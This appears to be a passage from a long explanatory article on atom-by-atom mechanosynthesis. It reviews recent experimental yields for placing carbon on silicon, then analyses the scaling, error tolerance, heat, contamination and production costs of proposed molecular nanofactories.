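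The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but in 7 of those it took a neighbouring atom instead of the target, so it was on target in only 20. In the remaining trial the molecule seems to have broken, and a large patch of the chip lost its hydrogen. The researchers then tried to remove a second hydrogen next to the first. The tool removed one in all 24 trials and was on target in 21. Across both sets of trials it missed about a fifth of the time, even though it can be aimed to within a fraction of an atom's width. This suggests that some part between the microscope and the carbon atom isn't stiff or stable enough, and the flexible legs are a likely cause.

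### Placing carbon

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same tool to add carbon at 4 K. Their preprint, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (27 May 2026), describes the following procedure.

1. The operator scans the hydrogen-capped chip with a molecule and chooses a clean site.
2. Short voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms that face each other across a trough between two rows of silicon. This leaves two dangling bonds.
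3. Away from the site, a higher voltage removes the iodine from the molecule and exposes its pair of carbon atoms.
4. The operator centres the molecule under the two dangling bonds, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the circuit that controls the height.
5. The chip moves towards the molecule and back again. The operator takes a picture, and if nothing has changed, repeats the move 0.05 nm deeper.
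6. When the picture changes, the operator moves the chip over an unused molecule and takes a close-up of the result.

In the researchers' simulation of the fifth step, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms as the gap closes. As the chip retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium stretches and breaks. The carbon pair, now standing on the chip by one end, tips over the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom. Electricity prepares the site and the tool, but mechanical motion alone supplies the energy for the transfer.

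The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks while the researchers kept scanning them. The operator could also bring a new molecule to an existing pair and add two more carbons, making a chain of four. Cowie and colleagues built two such chains side by side in four steps, and repeated each step many times to measure how often it worked.

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
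| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to a chain of four | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last figure comes from few trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent. A lower rate is also chemically plausible, because the finished chain stands right beside the pair that the operator wants to extend, and the new carbons may sometimes bond to the chain instead. This crowding would probably get worse in a dense solid, where every site has close neighbours.

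Of the 351 attempts in the table, 24 failed. In nine of them, the tool pulled a hydrogen off the chip instead of leaving its carbon there. Another eleven gave one-off results that the researchers could not explain. Heat is unlikely to have caused many of these failures. At 4 K the thermal energy kT is only 0.00034 eV, so, by the formula for competing reactions, an energy margin of 0.01 eV would keep the error rate below one in a trillion. The researchers suggest that the tool bends sideways, that the aim is sometimes off, or that hydrogen atoms tunnel across to the carbon.

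The yields also provide little evidence of how the tool would perform when warm, because they were measured in the cold. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds that compete as the chip retreats: 5.20 eV for the germanium–carbon bond to the tool and 5.14 eV for the silicon–carbon bond to the chip. By that comparison, the carbon should be slightly more likely to stay on the tool, yet it nearly always ended up on the chip, so bond strengths alone did not predict the result. Even if the real margin were 0.06 eV in the chip's favor, which would be ample at 4 K, at room temperature the carbon would stay on the tool about a tenth as often as it moved to the chip.

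### Long sequences and slow steps

The largest pattern in the May preprint is an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. If each placement succeeds 93 percent of the time, the chance that all nine succeed is 0.93⁹, or about 52 percent. For 100 placements, it falls to about 1 in 1,400. The smallest assembler in Freitas's estimate has 86 million atoms. Building it two atoms at a time with even odds of a perfect result would require a failure rate of about 1 in 60 million per placement, roughly four million times lower than the 7 percent failure rate above.

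This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. The operator can see the result of each step with the microscope and try again if a failure leaves the site unharmed. But a failure often changes the site. The operator then has to put hydrogen back on a stray dangling bond or remove an unidentified lump, and removing the lump may take a tool that doesn't exist yet.

Checking also takes time, because the procedure calls for a picture after every small step and another from a second molecule at the end. Neither of the 2026 preprints gives the time for one placement in its main text. Drexler calculated that a single device could perform a million operations a second. Even at one placement a minute, the instrument would be 60 million times slower. It also has only one building site, while a factory making kilograms of material would need trillions.

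Each tool is a molecule that can donate its carbon only once, and nobody has yet reloaded a spent one. This hardly matters on a surface with plenty of spares, because the operator can move on to another. But the tools in Freitas and Merkle's 2008 scheme have to recharge one another, as would those in any factory that made its own tools.

### A tool for taking silicon away

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) describes using the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen cap. The tool left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54 percent. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions, and the researchers could seldom complete more than about five steps in a row towards a planned structure.

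The difference between 54 and 93 percent comes largely from preparing the site. On capped silicon, hydrogen surrounds the two dangling bonds where the tool places the carbon, so the carbon has few other places to bond. On bare silicon, every atom nearby can react. Smalley was right here that the outcome of a reaction depends on all the atoms around it, but the operator controlled those atoms by capping them beforehand and needed no extra fingers to hold them.

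The researchers then redesigned the tool to favour removal. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 trials at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left any carbon behind. With no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 2 percent. However, some of these successful removals also knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it on the surface.

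In one of these cases the researchers picked up the loose atom with another tool, leaving the hole they had planned. They also cut an L shape about ten atoms in size at 77 K. The repair is a small example of the error correction that longer sequences would need, and the change of tool is good evidence that chemists can design for a particular outcome. Nobody could have swapped one atom of the tool to see the effect in the earlier experiments, which used ordinary tips.

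These results bear on the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for supporters of cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), argues that the fat-finger and sticky-finger problems were design problems in these systems, not fundamental barriers. That seems right, because a tool held a reactive piece of carbon and released it at a chosen site more than nine times in ten without water or enzymes, which Smalley had doubted was possible.

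His later prediction, that only a few reactions would work this way, has not been settled. The company has shown that its tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and add a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. Building a solid would take many more than these four operations. The carbon pair is also easy to place because its two ends are identical once the tool lets go. Biostasis reports that the company's next experiments involve carbon pairs with one or two hydrogens attached. A pair with one hydrogen has two different ends, so the operator would have to control its orientation as well as its position.

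### How much weight the results can bear

The products so far are very small. The nine pairs in the X are not joined to one another, and the longest carbon chain has four atoms. Every carbon structure remains attached to the silicon underneath. None is a gear, a bearing or another machine part, or a piece of diamond. The company has reached part of the first stage of the old timetable, on a different material, three years after the first three stages should have been complete.

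Silicon is also easier to work with than diamond. Neighbouring pairs of atoms along a row on its surface are about 0.38 nm apart, compared with 0.25 nm on diamond, so the tool can be less accurate. Chemists know how to clean and cap silicon, and the chip survives at least a dozen rounds of heating. Before the company developed these chips, its method for making a flat crystalline tip inside the microscope took anywhere from a few hours to a month, even with silicon. With diamond, the company would face most of the difficulties that stopped Moriarty.

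The researchers infer what they made from the images, from changes in the tool's imaging after it reacts, and from simulations of what each structure should look like. Nobody has identified the products by an independent chemical method. The match is close for a single carbon pair, and other experiments have produced the same feature from acetylene gas. The four-carbon chain is less certain, because nobody had seen it before and the simulated image has a dark line that the real one lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing line to limited resolution. They also calculate that the chain is more stable than the alternatives by over 2 eV, so their interpretation is probably correct.

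All of the experimental results come from one company, which hopes to sell the technology and has filed patents on it. Blue and colleagues disclose this interest and say that the underlying data belong to the company and are not public, though academics may ask for them. Allis's biography credits the company with the first mechanosynthesis that removes atoms, but Oyabu's group had removed silicon atoms by force 23 years earlier. The claim to have been first with carbon is much stronger.

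Peer review has been slow. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools* (Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, lists the two papers from 2025 as submitted to journals, and the two from 2026 are also preprints. Other surface scientists had some chance to ask questions in June, when Thanabalasingam presented the method in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (2026) at the Canadian Association of Physicists' congress. Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions, and by October 2026 no other laboratory appeared to have repeated the experiments. Doing so would require the tool molecules, the silicon chips and a microscope modified to hold them. The company has published recipes for the molecules and the chips.

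## How a factory of molecular machines would reach kilogram output

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a tool that adds two at a time, like the one CBN Nano Technologies used, would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ successful placements to make a kilogram. Even at the million operations a second that Drexler calculated, one device would take about 800 billion years. Making the kilogram in 10⁴ seconds would require 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once, because each can make only 10¹⁰ placements in that time.

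All 2.5 × 10¹⁵ programmable arms would weigh only about half a gram, based on the ten million atoms that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* allows for each. The hard part is making that many arms, then supplying them with material, cooling and directing them, and assembling what they make. *Molecular Nanotechnology*, from Zyvex Labs, a company founded to build assemblers, warns that running so many arms in parallel would take at least as much development as the arm itself.

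Proponents have two answers. Small machines work much faster for their weight than large ones, and a system of machines can build more machines.

### Why smaller machines produce more

Suppose an engineer shrinks a machine to a tenth of its length in every direction, with the same material and the same stress on its parts. The force that a part can bear depends on its cross-section, so it falls a hundredfold. The part's mass falls a thousandfold, so it can accelerate ten times as hard, and it has only a tenth as far to go. It therefore moves at the same speed as before but completes ten times as many cycles per second. For a machine of length L,

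cycles per second ∝ 1/L

If the pieces the machine handles shrink with it, its output per kilogram of machinery also rises as 1/L. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, gives a steeper law of 1/L⁴. By that law, shrinking a tool from 10 cm to 100 nm would multiply its relative output by 10²⁴.

The steeper law assumes that each operation adds the same amount of material whatever the size of the tool, which is true of tools that place single molecules. A laboratory microscope and a 100 nm arm both add two atoms at a time, but the microscope weighs far more. The gentler law fits the later stages of a factory, where bigger machines handle bigger pieces.

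Rintamaki objects to extending such laws down to the nanometre scale, because materials behave differently there. But the claim of a million operations a second doesn't depend heavily on those laws. The calculations in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* have an arm moving 10 nm in a microsecond, which is one centimetre per second, or about a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary factory robot.

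### Growing from one machine to a kilogram

If a manufacturing system starts with mass N₀ and doubles every T, its mass after time t is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A reasonable starting mass is 10⁻¹⁸ kg, or about 50 million carbon atoms. This is between the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal assembler and the 86 million in Freitas's estimate. Growing from there to a kilogram takes about 60 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for 60 doublings |
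|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | 2 months |
| 1 month | 5 years |

The system would gain nearly all of its mass in the last few doublings. After 30 doublings it would weigh about a microgram, and the last doubling would add half a kilogram.

Bacteria provide the best measured comparison. A cell of *E. coli* weighs about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, so it would need about 52 doublings to produce a kilogram of cells. Fast-growing bacteria double every 20 minutes, so this would take about 17 hours. No real culture grows that fast for that long, because the cells run short of food and oxygen.

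Bacteria are systems of molecular machines that can take in simple chemicals and copy themselves in under an hour, so a doubling time of an hour is not absurd in itself. But bacteria are soft, work in water and produce separate cells, not the parts of one large object. They also repair themselves constantly, and when one cell dies its neighbours carry on, whereas a factory's machines depend on each other much more.

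Some of the calculated doubling times are far shorter than those of bacteria. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates 40 seconds for a system of programmable arms and one second for a system of specialised machines, but leaves the limits set by heat to a fuller analysis. These limits look severe. Freitas estimates that working arms give off about a megawatt per kilogram, so a kilogram of them would need the cooling system of a small power station. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, a summary written by supporters, claims only that productive capacity would double in "mere days or less".

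### Inside Drexler's factory

The example factory in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, the factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules and every hour makes a one-kilogram object about 20 cm across.

The factory first sorts the molecules. Pockets in its wall bind the wanted molecule on the outside and release it on the inside, and further sets of pockets remove impurities that got past the first. The machinery then lines up the molecules so that each arrives at the next step in a known position.

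The molecular mills come next. In them, moving belts carry molecular tools past the growing parts. Where two belts meet, a tool presses against a part and a reaction takes place. Each station repeats a single reaction, so it needs no instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares a mill station with a programmable arm, each adding about half a million atoms a second. The station contains only about 250,000 atoms, while the arm contains ten million, so mills produce 40 times as much for their weight. But making a new kind of part requires a new mill.

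The mills make standard blocks up to a micrometre across. Programmable arms then join these blocks into larger ones, and still larger arms join those, in a process called convergent assembly. Drexler's factory has ten stages in all, and the machines get bigger and slower at each one. Products can vary because the arms can arrange the same blocks in different ways.

The timing is easiest to follow in a simpler version by Merkle, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* works through.

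1. A module joins eight blocks, each half a metre wide, into a product one metre wide. Suppose this takes 100 seconds.
2. A module of half the size moves its blocks half as far, so it takes 50 seconds. Four of these modules can therefore supply the eight blocks in 100 seconds.
3. Sixteen modules of a quarter of the size supply those four, and so on downwards.
4. Thirty halvings lead from a metre to a nanometre, where joining eight blocks takes about 100 nanoseconds.

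The first product would appear after 200 to 300 seconds, and another would follow every 100 seconds. Four half-size modules take up half the space of one full-size module, so all the smaller stages together need no more room than the largest one. The factory would occupy about 16 cubic metres and could in theory copy itself in just under half an hour.

These times cover only moving blocks. According to Rintamaki, Drexler's factory would give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat while making a kilogram an hour. A solid cube of diamond one metre wide weighs 3.5 tonnes, so making one every 100 seconds at the same heat per kilogram would release about 140 megawatts. A real factory would probably have to run much more slowly or make mostly hollow products.

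Larger factories of this type also take longer to copy themselves. Doubling a factory's length multiplies its mass by eight but its output by only four, so the copying time doubles. The time therefore rises as the cube root of the mass, while for living things it rises as the fourth root. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that with a thousandfold increase in mass, copying takes ten times as long for a factory and 5.6 times as long for an organism. The formula with a fixed doubling time thus fits a growing number of same-sized factories better than a single factory that keeps getting bigger.

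### A second design

In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, tried to fill the gaps in Drexler's account. He pointed out that Drexler had not described the assembly operations, the robots that would perform them or how to control those robots. Nobody had counted how many mill stations a factory would need to make all its own parts, either.

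Phoenix designed a factory without mills. It consists mainly of fabricators, which are self-contained programmable machines about 200 nm across. Each one takes three hours to build a block about its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Larger machines then join the blocks in 19 rounds to make a cube 10.5 cm wide. The blocks have interlocking ridges, so joining them requires no chemistry. The fabricators spend almost all of the three hours placing atoms, and moving the blocks through the factory takes only a few seconds.

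| | Drexler's factory | Phoenix's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 kg in 1 hour | 4 kg in 3 hours |
| Mass of the factory | about 1 kg | about 9 kg |
| Waste heat | 1.1 kW | about 200 kW |
| Time to copy itself | about 1 hour | 9 to 12 hours |

Every figure in the table is a calculation. Phoenix based his three-hour figure on an assembler design by Merkle and called the estimate "plausible, though not defensible". His factory copies itself more slowly than Drexler's partly because walls, spare parts and handling machines add weight without adding output.

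Phoenix also worked out how to grow the factory from a single fabricator. The sequence has about 60 devices, each roughly twice as large as the one before it, and takes about 40 days. This comes to around 15 hours per doubling, five times as long as a fabricator needs to make one block.

The 40-day estimate is a minimum that assumes every design works the first time. Phoenix expected most of the devices to need little new engineering, since each closely resembles the one before it. But if each needed a month of testing and repairs, the sequence would take five years. The estimate also starts from a working fabricator, and Phoenix did not estimate how long developing one would take.

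### Free assemblers and grey goo

A free-standing assembler like the one in *Engines of Creation* has to carry everything it needs, including a computer or tape reader, a power supply, a way to take in raw materials and all the tools for copying itself. This makes it complicated and probably wasteful. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that one floating assembler design would use 80 to 300 times as much energy per kilogram as *E. coli* does to copy itself. A swarm of these machines would also have to cooperate to build a large object, and Phoenix says engineers do not yet understand such cooperation well.

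Machines fixed inside a factory can share a power supply and a computer, and each can specialise. Zyvex Labs calls this "exponential assembly". The machines still make more machines, but an outside computer sends them instructions, whereas a living cell carries its own in its DNA. The company considers this simpler and safer.

Drexler and Phoenix made the same argument in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler's newspaper article about the paper, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), summarized its message, which was that systems without self-replicating machines are simpler and more efficient. Output can still grow exponentially because one factory can make another, but a new factory cannot run until someone supplies it with feedstock, power, cooling and instructions.

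Drexler was trying to calm a fear he had helped start. *Engines of Creation* had warned of "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines that could live off natural materials might multiply out of control and consume the living world. The fear spread after Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about the dangers of self-replicating technology in *Wired* in 2000. Freitas responded with a paper that, by Rintamaki's account, argued that a swarm of such machines would give off so much heat that people could easily detect and stop it.

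Drexler accepted that runaway replicators would not break any law of physics, but argued that manufacturing does not require them. Grey goo is therefore unlikely as an industrial accident, since a machine bolted into a factory cannot supply itself with raw material elsewhere. Someone might still build free replicators on purpose, though they would have to solve extra problems that a factory avoids.

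### Where the factory could fail

A misplaced atom often does no harm, but a misshapen block can jam the larger machines that handle it. A factory could avoid such jams by discarding bad blocks. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites an analysis showing that a hierarchy of assembly steps can then produce complex structures without great accuracy at any step. It also cites a warning that output tends to collapse abruptly once defects become too common.

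The share of Phoenix's blocks that are perfect could change abruptly with the error rate. At one error in 10⁸ atoms, the rate that Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate, a block of 1.4 billion atoms would have 14 errors on average, and only about one in a million blocks would be perfect. At one error in 10¹⁰, about 87 percent would be perfect.

In the basic version of Phoenix's factory, when a block fails, the fabricator shuts down permanently with the block still inside. Phoenix considers this acceptable as long as chemical errors are not much more common than damage from background radiation, which hits about one fabricator in ten million during each three-hour cycle. If every misplaced atom ruined a block, matching that figure would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁶ per atom, over ten times stricter than Drexler's goal for mature systems. The real requirement is looser because many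 errors would be harmless, but nobody knows how much looser. If errors were too common, the factory would need extra machinery to find and remove faulty blocks.

Radiation is a problem mainly because the factory has so many parts. Drexler estimates that a cubic micrometre of small machinery has up to a 3 percent chance of damage in a year. A single fabricator's chance is about 1 in 4,000, but Phoenix's factory has more than 10¹⁷ fabricators and would lose about ten billion of them each cycle.

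Phoenix deals with these losses by installing nine units wherever the factory needs eight. A group of nine fails only if at least two of its units fail. If each unit has a small chance q of failing, the group's chance of failing is about 36q². Starting from q = 0.00024, this gives 2 in a million for a group of nine fabricators, 2 in ten billion for a group of nine such groups, and 1 in 10¹⁸ one level higher. Phoenix uses four levels for safety, which requires about 60 percent more fabricators.

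This remedy is very effective if the failures are independent. A single particle that wrecked several neighbouring fabricators could defeat it, and Phoenix acknowledges that he would then have to spread the spares further apart. The remedy also relies on a damaged machine stopping or otherwise revealing the fault. Rintamaki thinks Drexler overlooks this problem in *Nanosystems*, where he assumes that failures happen fast and are easy to detect. A slightly damaged tool might go on making slightly wrong parts.

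Phoenix's factory also gives off more than a hundred times as much waste heat per kilogram of product as Drexler's, or about 62 eV per atom compared with 0.5 eV. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes 3.6 eV, so Drexler's figure leaves very little room for waste. When two atoms snap together, the energy they release turns into heat unless the machine is stiff enough to resist the pull and recover the energy, as it would from a spring. Phoenix assumed that the machine would recover none of this energy and allowed generously for friction.

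Phoenix's factory would produce 200 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a hundred electric kettles, in a box of roughly half a cubic metre. He proposed to remove the heat with a liquid carrying tiny capsules of ice, which would absorb it as they melted. Less than two litres of liquid a second would be enough. The pressure needed to drive the liquid through very narrow channels rises with the square of their length, so he divided the factory into eight slabs with shorter channels.

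That seems workable, and a factory that overheated could run more slowly, so heat threatens the promised speed more than the whole idea. If a factory could not double in an hour, Rintamaki thinks the most likely reason would be that total losses in its motors, gearboxes and other parts were far higher than Drexler calculated.

Contamination could do more lasting damage, since a stray molecule might bond permanently to a tool. Supplying a kilogram of carbon as acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. A sorting system that let through one wrong molecule in 10¹⁵ would still admit 25 billion contaminants. Phoenix concluded that every fabricator would need its own final purification step. The factory would also have to release its products without letting air in, and he suggested assembling them inside a sealed balloon attached to the outlet.

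Sending instructions looks easier. A complicated block might take 70 gigabytes to describe, at up to 50 bytes per atom, but the factory would reuse a few designs many times. Phoenix estimated that a file of about 100 gigabytes could describe the whole factory, and that the factory could broadcast this file to all its fabricators at once.

Checking the work is a more serious problem. Phoenix's factory uses hardly any sensors because it relies on the same movement always having the same result. The researchers at CBN Nano Technologies could not rely on this and had to keep taking pictures. Taking even one picture for each of 10²⁵ placements would be impractical, so a factory would have to make most placements without checking them, which would require chemistry far more reliable than anyone has demonstrated.

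The calculations for both factories also assume machines that nobody has fully designed. Phoenix assumes a working fabricator but says that not even a complete set of specifications exists for one. Drexler's factory can copy itself only if it can make every one of its own parts, and no one has published a parts list detailed enough to check this. Rintamaki leaves the claim of a kilogram an hour "in a state of limbo" because convergent assembly is so far from anything that exists.

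Engineers could test some of the system without mechanosynthesis. Zyvex Labs proposed practising with micrometre-sized parts made with chip-industry methods, because people can see what goes wrong under a microscope. Success would show that machines can join blocks reliably in many stages, but the fabricators or mills needed to make the factory's blocks do not exist.

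## What a kilogram would cost, and what would stay scarce

If someone built a working nanofactory, its products would still cost something, and proponents' estimates vary widely. In *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, a conference abstract, Drexler expected intricate molecular systems to cost tens of cents per kilogram in bulk. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, put the cost of energy alone at about a dollar per kilogram. One assembler design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would use about $100,000 worth of energy per kilogram.

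All three figures are the cost of making one more kilogram after somebody has designed the product and built the factory. They leave out much of what people pay for in a laptop or a medicine.

### The parts of a price

For a product weighing w kilograms, a simple formula is

price = w × (f + pE + K/M) + D/n + R

Here f is the cost of the feedstock for one kilogram of product. E is the energy the factory must buy per kilogram, and p is its price. K is the cost of the factory and M is the total mass it makes before it wears out, so K/M is the factory cost per kilogram. D is the cost of designing and testing the product, which the seller spreads over n copies. R covers everything else, including licence fees, taxes, insurance, delivery, advertising and profit.

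The terms in brackets grow with the product's weight, while D/n does not depend on it. The bracketed terms make up the marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit once the design and the factory exist. Claims that molecular manufacturing would make almost anything cheaply are mostly about these terms.

The formula has no separate term for labour or waste. *Unbounding the Future* predicts that a running plant would need very few workers, because the basic operations are too small to do by hand, and that leftover material would be pure enough to use elsewhere.

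### Feedstock and energy

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the price of feedstock such as propane at $0.10 to $0.50 per kilogram and predicts that materials will make up most of the production cost. That can be true only if the factory uses very little energy, but another calculation in the same book suggests it would use more.

Each carbon atom inside a diamond has four bonds and shares each one with a neighbour, which works out at two bonds per atom. A carbon–carbon bond takes about 556 zeptojoules (zJ) to break, one zeptojoule being 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose the factory loses that much energy as heat for every bond it forms. It then loses 1,112 zJ per atom, and for a kilogram of carbon the loss is

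1.112 × 10⁻¹⁸ J × 5.0 × 10²⁵ atoms ≈ 5.6 × 10⁷ J

This is 56 megajoules (MJ), or about 15.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At the book's electricity price of $0.10 per kWh, it costs $1.55, three to fifteen times as much as the feedstock.

Freitas and Merkle call 1,112 zJ a theoretical minimum, but that is true only if every bond wastes its full energy. A stiff machine might recover some of that energy, as Drexler proposed, and a poorly designed one could waste far more. The table gives the cost for several estimates, assuming the factory buys all the energy as electricity at $0.10 per kWh, and includes a bacterium for comparison.

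| Source of the estimate | Energy per kg | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nearly reversible mills | 0.1 MJ | $0.003 |
| Drexler's example factory (1.1 kW at 1 kg per hour) | 4 MJ | $0.11 |
| *E. coli* copying itself | 48 MJ | $1.33 |
| One bond energy lost per bond formed | 56 MJ | $1.55 |
| Phoenix's factory | about 500 MJ | about $14 |
| Freitas and Merkle's assembler, powered by sound waves | 3.8 million MJ | about $100,000 |

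The figures for the mills and the bacterium come from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Freitas and Merkle thought later designs could greatly improve on the last row, because their assembler would put only about 0.001 percent of its energy to use.

Drexler's "tens of cents" matches the second row, where $0.11 for energy plus $0.10 to $0.50 for feedstock gives $0.21 to $0.61 per kilogram. With one bond energy lost per bond, the total is about $1.65 to $2.05, and with Phoenix's factory it is over $14. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so there are no measurements to show which row is closest. The lowest estimates depend on low losses in moving parts, which is the part of Drexler's analysis that Rintamaki doubted most.

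Even at $14 per kilogram, a computer would be cheap, but a brick would be expensive, so the uncertainty about energy matters most for goods that people buy by the tonne.

### Could the factory produce energy?

Drexler has also claimed that the process could release more energy than it takes in. The chemistry allows this because the feedstock is also a fuel.

Acetylene stores a lot of chemical energy. Using it to make a kilogram of diamond, plus hydrogen gas, releases about 9 MJ, and burning the hydrogen in air releases about 12 MJ more. The total of 21 MJ is 2.6 eV per carbon atom, so a factory whose machinery wastes less than this per atom has energy left over.

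Drexler's example factory wastes about 0.5 eV per atom as heat, which would leave an energy surplus of roughly 17 MJ, or nearly 5 kWh, per kilogram. A factory that wasted 6.9 eV (1,112 zJ) per atom would instead need to buy almost 10 kWh per kilogram. Phoenix's factory, at 62 eV per atom, would need far more. Drexler's claim is therefore correct if his estimate of the waste heat is correct.

The buyer has already paid for the surplus energy in the price of the feedstock. Burning the same acetylene in a furnace would release about 54 MJ. Turning it into diamond leaves 33 MJ of that in the diamond, which would itself burn at a high enough temperature.

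Energetic feedstocks can also be expensive. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, calculated that the energy in a kilogram of acetylene's bonds would cost about $1.85 if bought as electricity, but the gas itself sold for about $18, compared with $0.90 for propane delivered to a home. Acetylene was expensive because the law requires special tanks to transport it. Saving a dollar or two on electricity would not justify buying it at that price, so a cheap factory would have to run on propane or make its own acetylene.

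### The factory's own cost

Precise manufacturing equipment is usually very expensive, and if a nanofactory were too, cheap feedstock would do little to make its goods cheap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the active surfaces of computer chips at about $6.9 million per kilogram. Freitas's home nanofactory would weigh 10 kg and make 44,000 kg of goods in ten years. If it cost as much per kilogram as those chip surfaces, it would cost $69 million, adding about $1,560 to the cost of each kilogram of goods.

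Self-replication removes nearly all of this cost. If another nanofactory makes the machine for $1 per kilogram, the machine costs $10 and adds only 0.02 cents to each kilogram of goods. More generally, a factory that makes G times its own weight before it wears out raises the cost of its products by a fraction of about 1/G, and G is 4,400 for Freitas's machine. Even a factory that made its own weight in goods every hour and wore out after four days would add only about 1 percent.

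Merkle used the potato as his example in an article for MIT Technology Review. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet it sells for less than a dollar a pound because it can make more potatoes when given soil, water, air and sunlight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the same argument with wood and wheat, and *Unbounding the Future* concludes that manufactured products could be "as inexpensive as potatoes".

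The potato shows that something can be very complicated at the molecular scale and still be cheap to copy. But evolution produced the potato's basic design, so nobody had to pay for it, and a potato plant can make only potatoes. A nanofactory would have to make whatever its owner asked for, and someone would have to design every product.

Farming also shows that self-copying alone doesn't bring prices down to the cost of matter and energy. Farmers pay for land, fertiliser and machinery, and hauliers and shops add their own costs. Freitas puts the 2005 price of bread and meat at $3 to $5 per kilogram. He regards agriculture as a biological nanotechnology that already has much of the cost advantage, so he expects food prices to fall much less than those of shoes or computers.

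A low marginal cost also depends on spare capacity. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (2003) pointed out that most existing factories could also make a few extra units cheaply if they had spare capacity. They usually run near capacity, so extra output means paying for more equipment. Goods would cost little more than their feedstock only if nanofactories stood idle much of the time, as home computers do.

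That seems likely if a factory costs $10 to make, because people would own more capacity than they needed. It is much less likely for an early factory that cannot copy itself. Hanson also asked how much less efficient a general-purpose machine would be than a specialised one, since most manufacturing equipment today is highly specialised.

### A chair and a computer

Drexler's scheme for molecular manufacturing implies that a kilogram of computer and a kilogram of chair would cost about the same to copy, because they take about the same number of placements. Marginal cost would therefore depend little on a product's complexity, although some people say that complexity would replace the scarcity of materials in determining cost.

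By Freitas's figures, good shoes cost about $100 per kilogram in 2005 and a good laptop about $1,000 per kilogram. If everything cost $1 per kilogram, a two-kilogram laptop would cost $2 to copy and a five-kilogram chair $5. According to the publisher's description of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013), solar arrays would cost no more than cardboard and aluminium foil.

Hanson disagrees with Drexler about a good deal, but in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he agreed that marginal costs would usually be close to the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. He also agreed that they would vary far less from one pound of product to another.

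A complex product could cost somewhat more to copy. Programmable arms make only a fortieth as much for their weight as specialised mills, so varied products would need more machinery. But with a self-copying factory, forty times 0.02 cents is only 0.8 cents per kilogram.

Defects could matter much more. A chair still works with some misplaced atoms, but a computer might not. If only half the copies worked, each good one would cost twice as much, and if one in a hundred did, a hundred times as much. Freitas and Merkle put the eventual cost of a molecular computer memory at anywhere from $1 to $1,000 per kilogram.

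The elements in a product would also affect its cost. Freitas lists 2005 prices of $110 per kilogram for silicon in silane gas, $354 for phosphorus in phosphine, and $1,150 for germanium. A product that was 1 percent germanium by weight would need $11.50 worth of it per kilogram, more than Freitas's estimate for all the other ingredients, energy and machinery combined. Scarcity would therefore still matter for any product that needs an uncommon element.

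A better process can make a common element much cheaper. Freitas's example is aluminium, which sold for $16 a pound in 1884, when people used it for fine tableware. The Hall process, discovered in 1886, extracts the metal with electricity, and by 1914 the price had fallen to $0.19 a pound. The price could fall this far because aluminium is abundant in the Earth's crust. A similar process could not do the same for gold, because gold atoms are rare.

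Products would also need less material. Freitas assumes that durable goods made of diamond-like materials would weigh a tenth as much, so a two-tonne car would weigh 200 kg and cost $200 at his price. Drexler expects aircraft and spacecraft structures to weigh about a fiftieth of what they do now. Stronger materials would help most where strength determines a product's weight, and would do little for food, since people would still need to eat about as much.

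### The first copy

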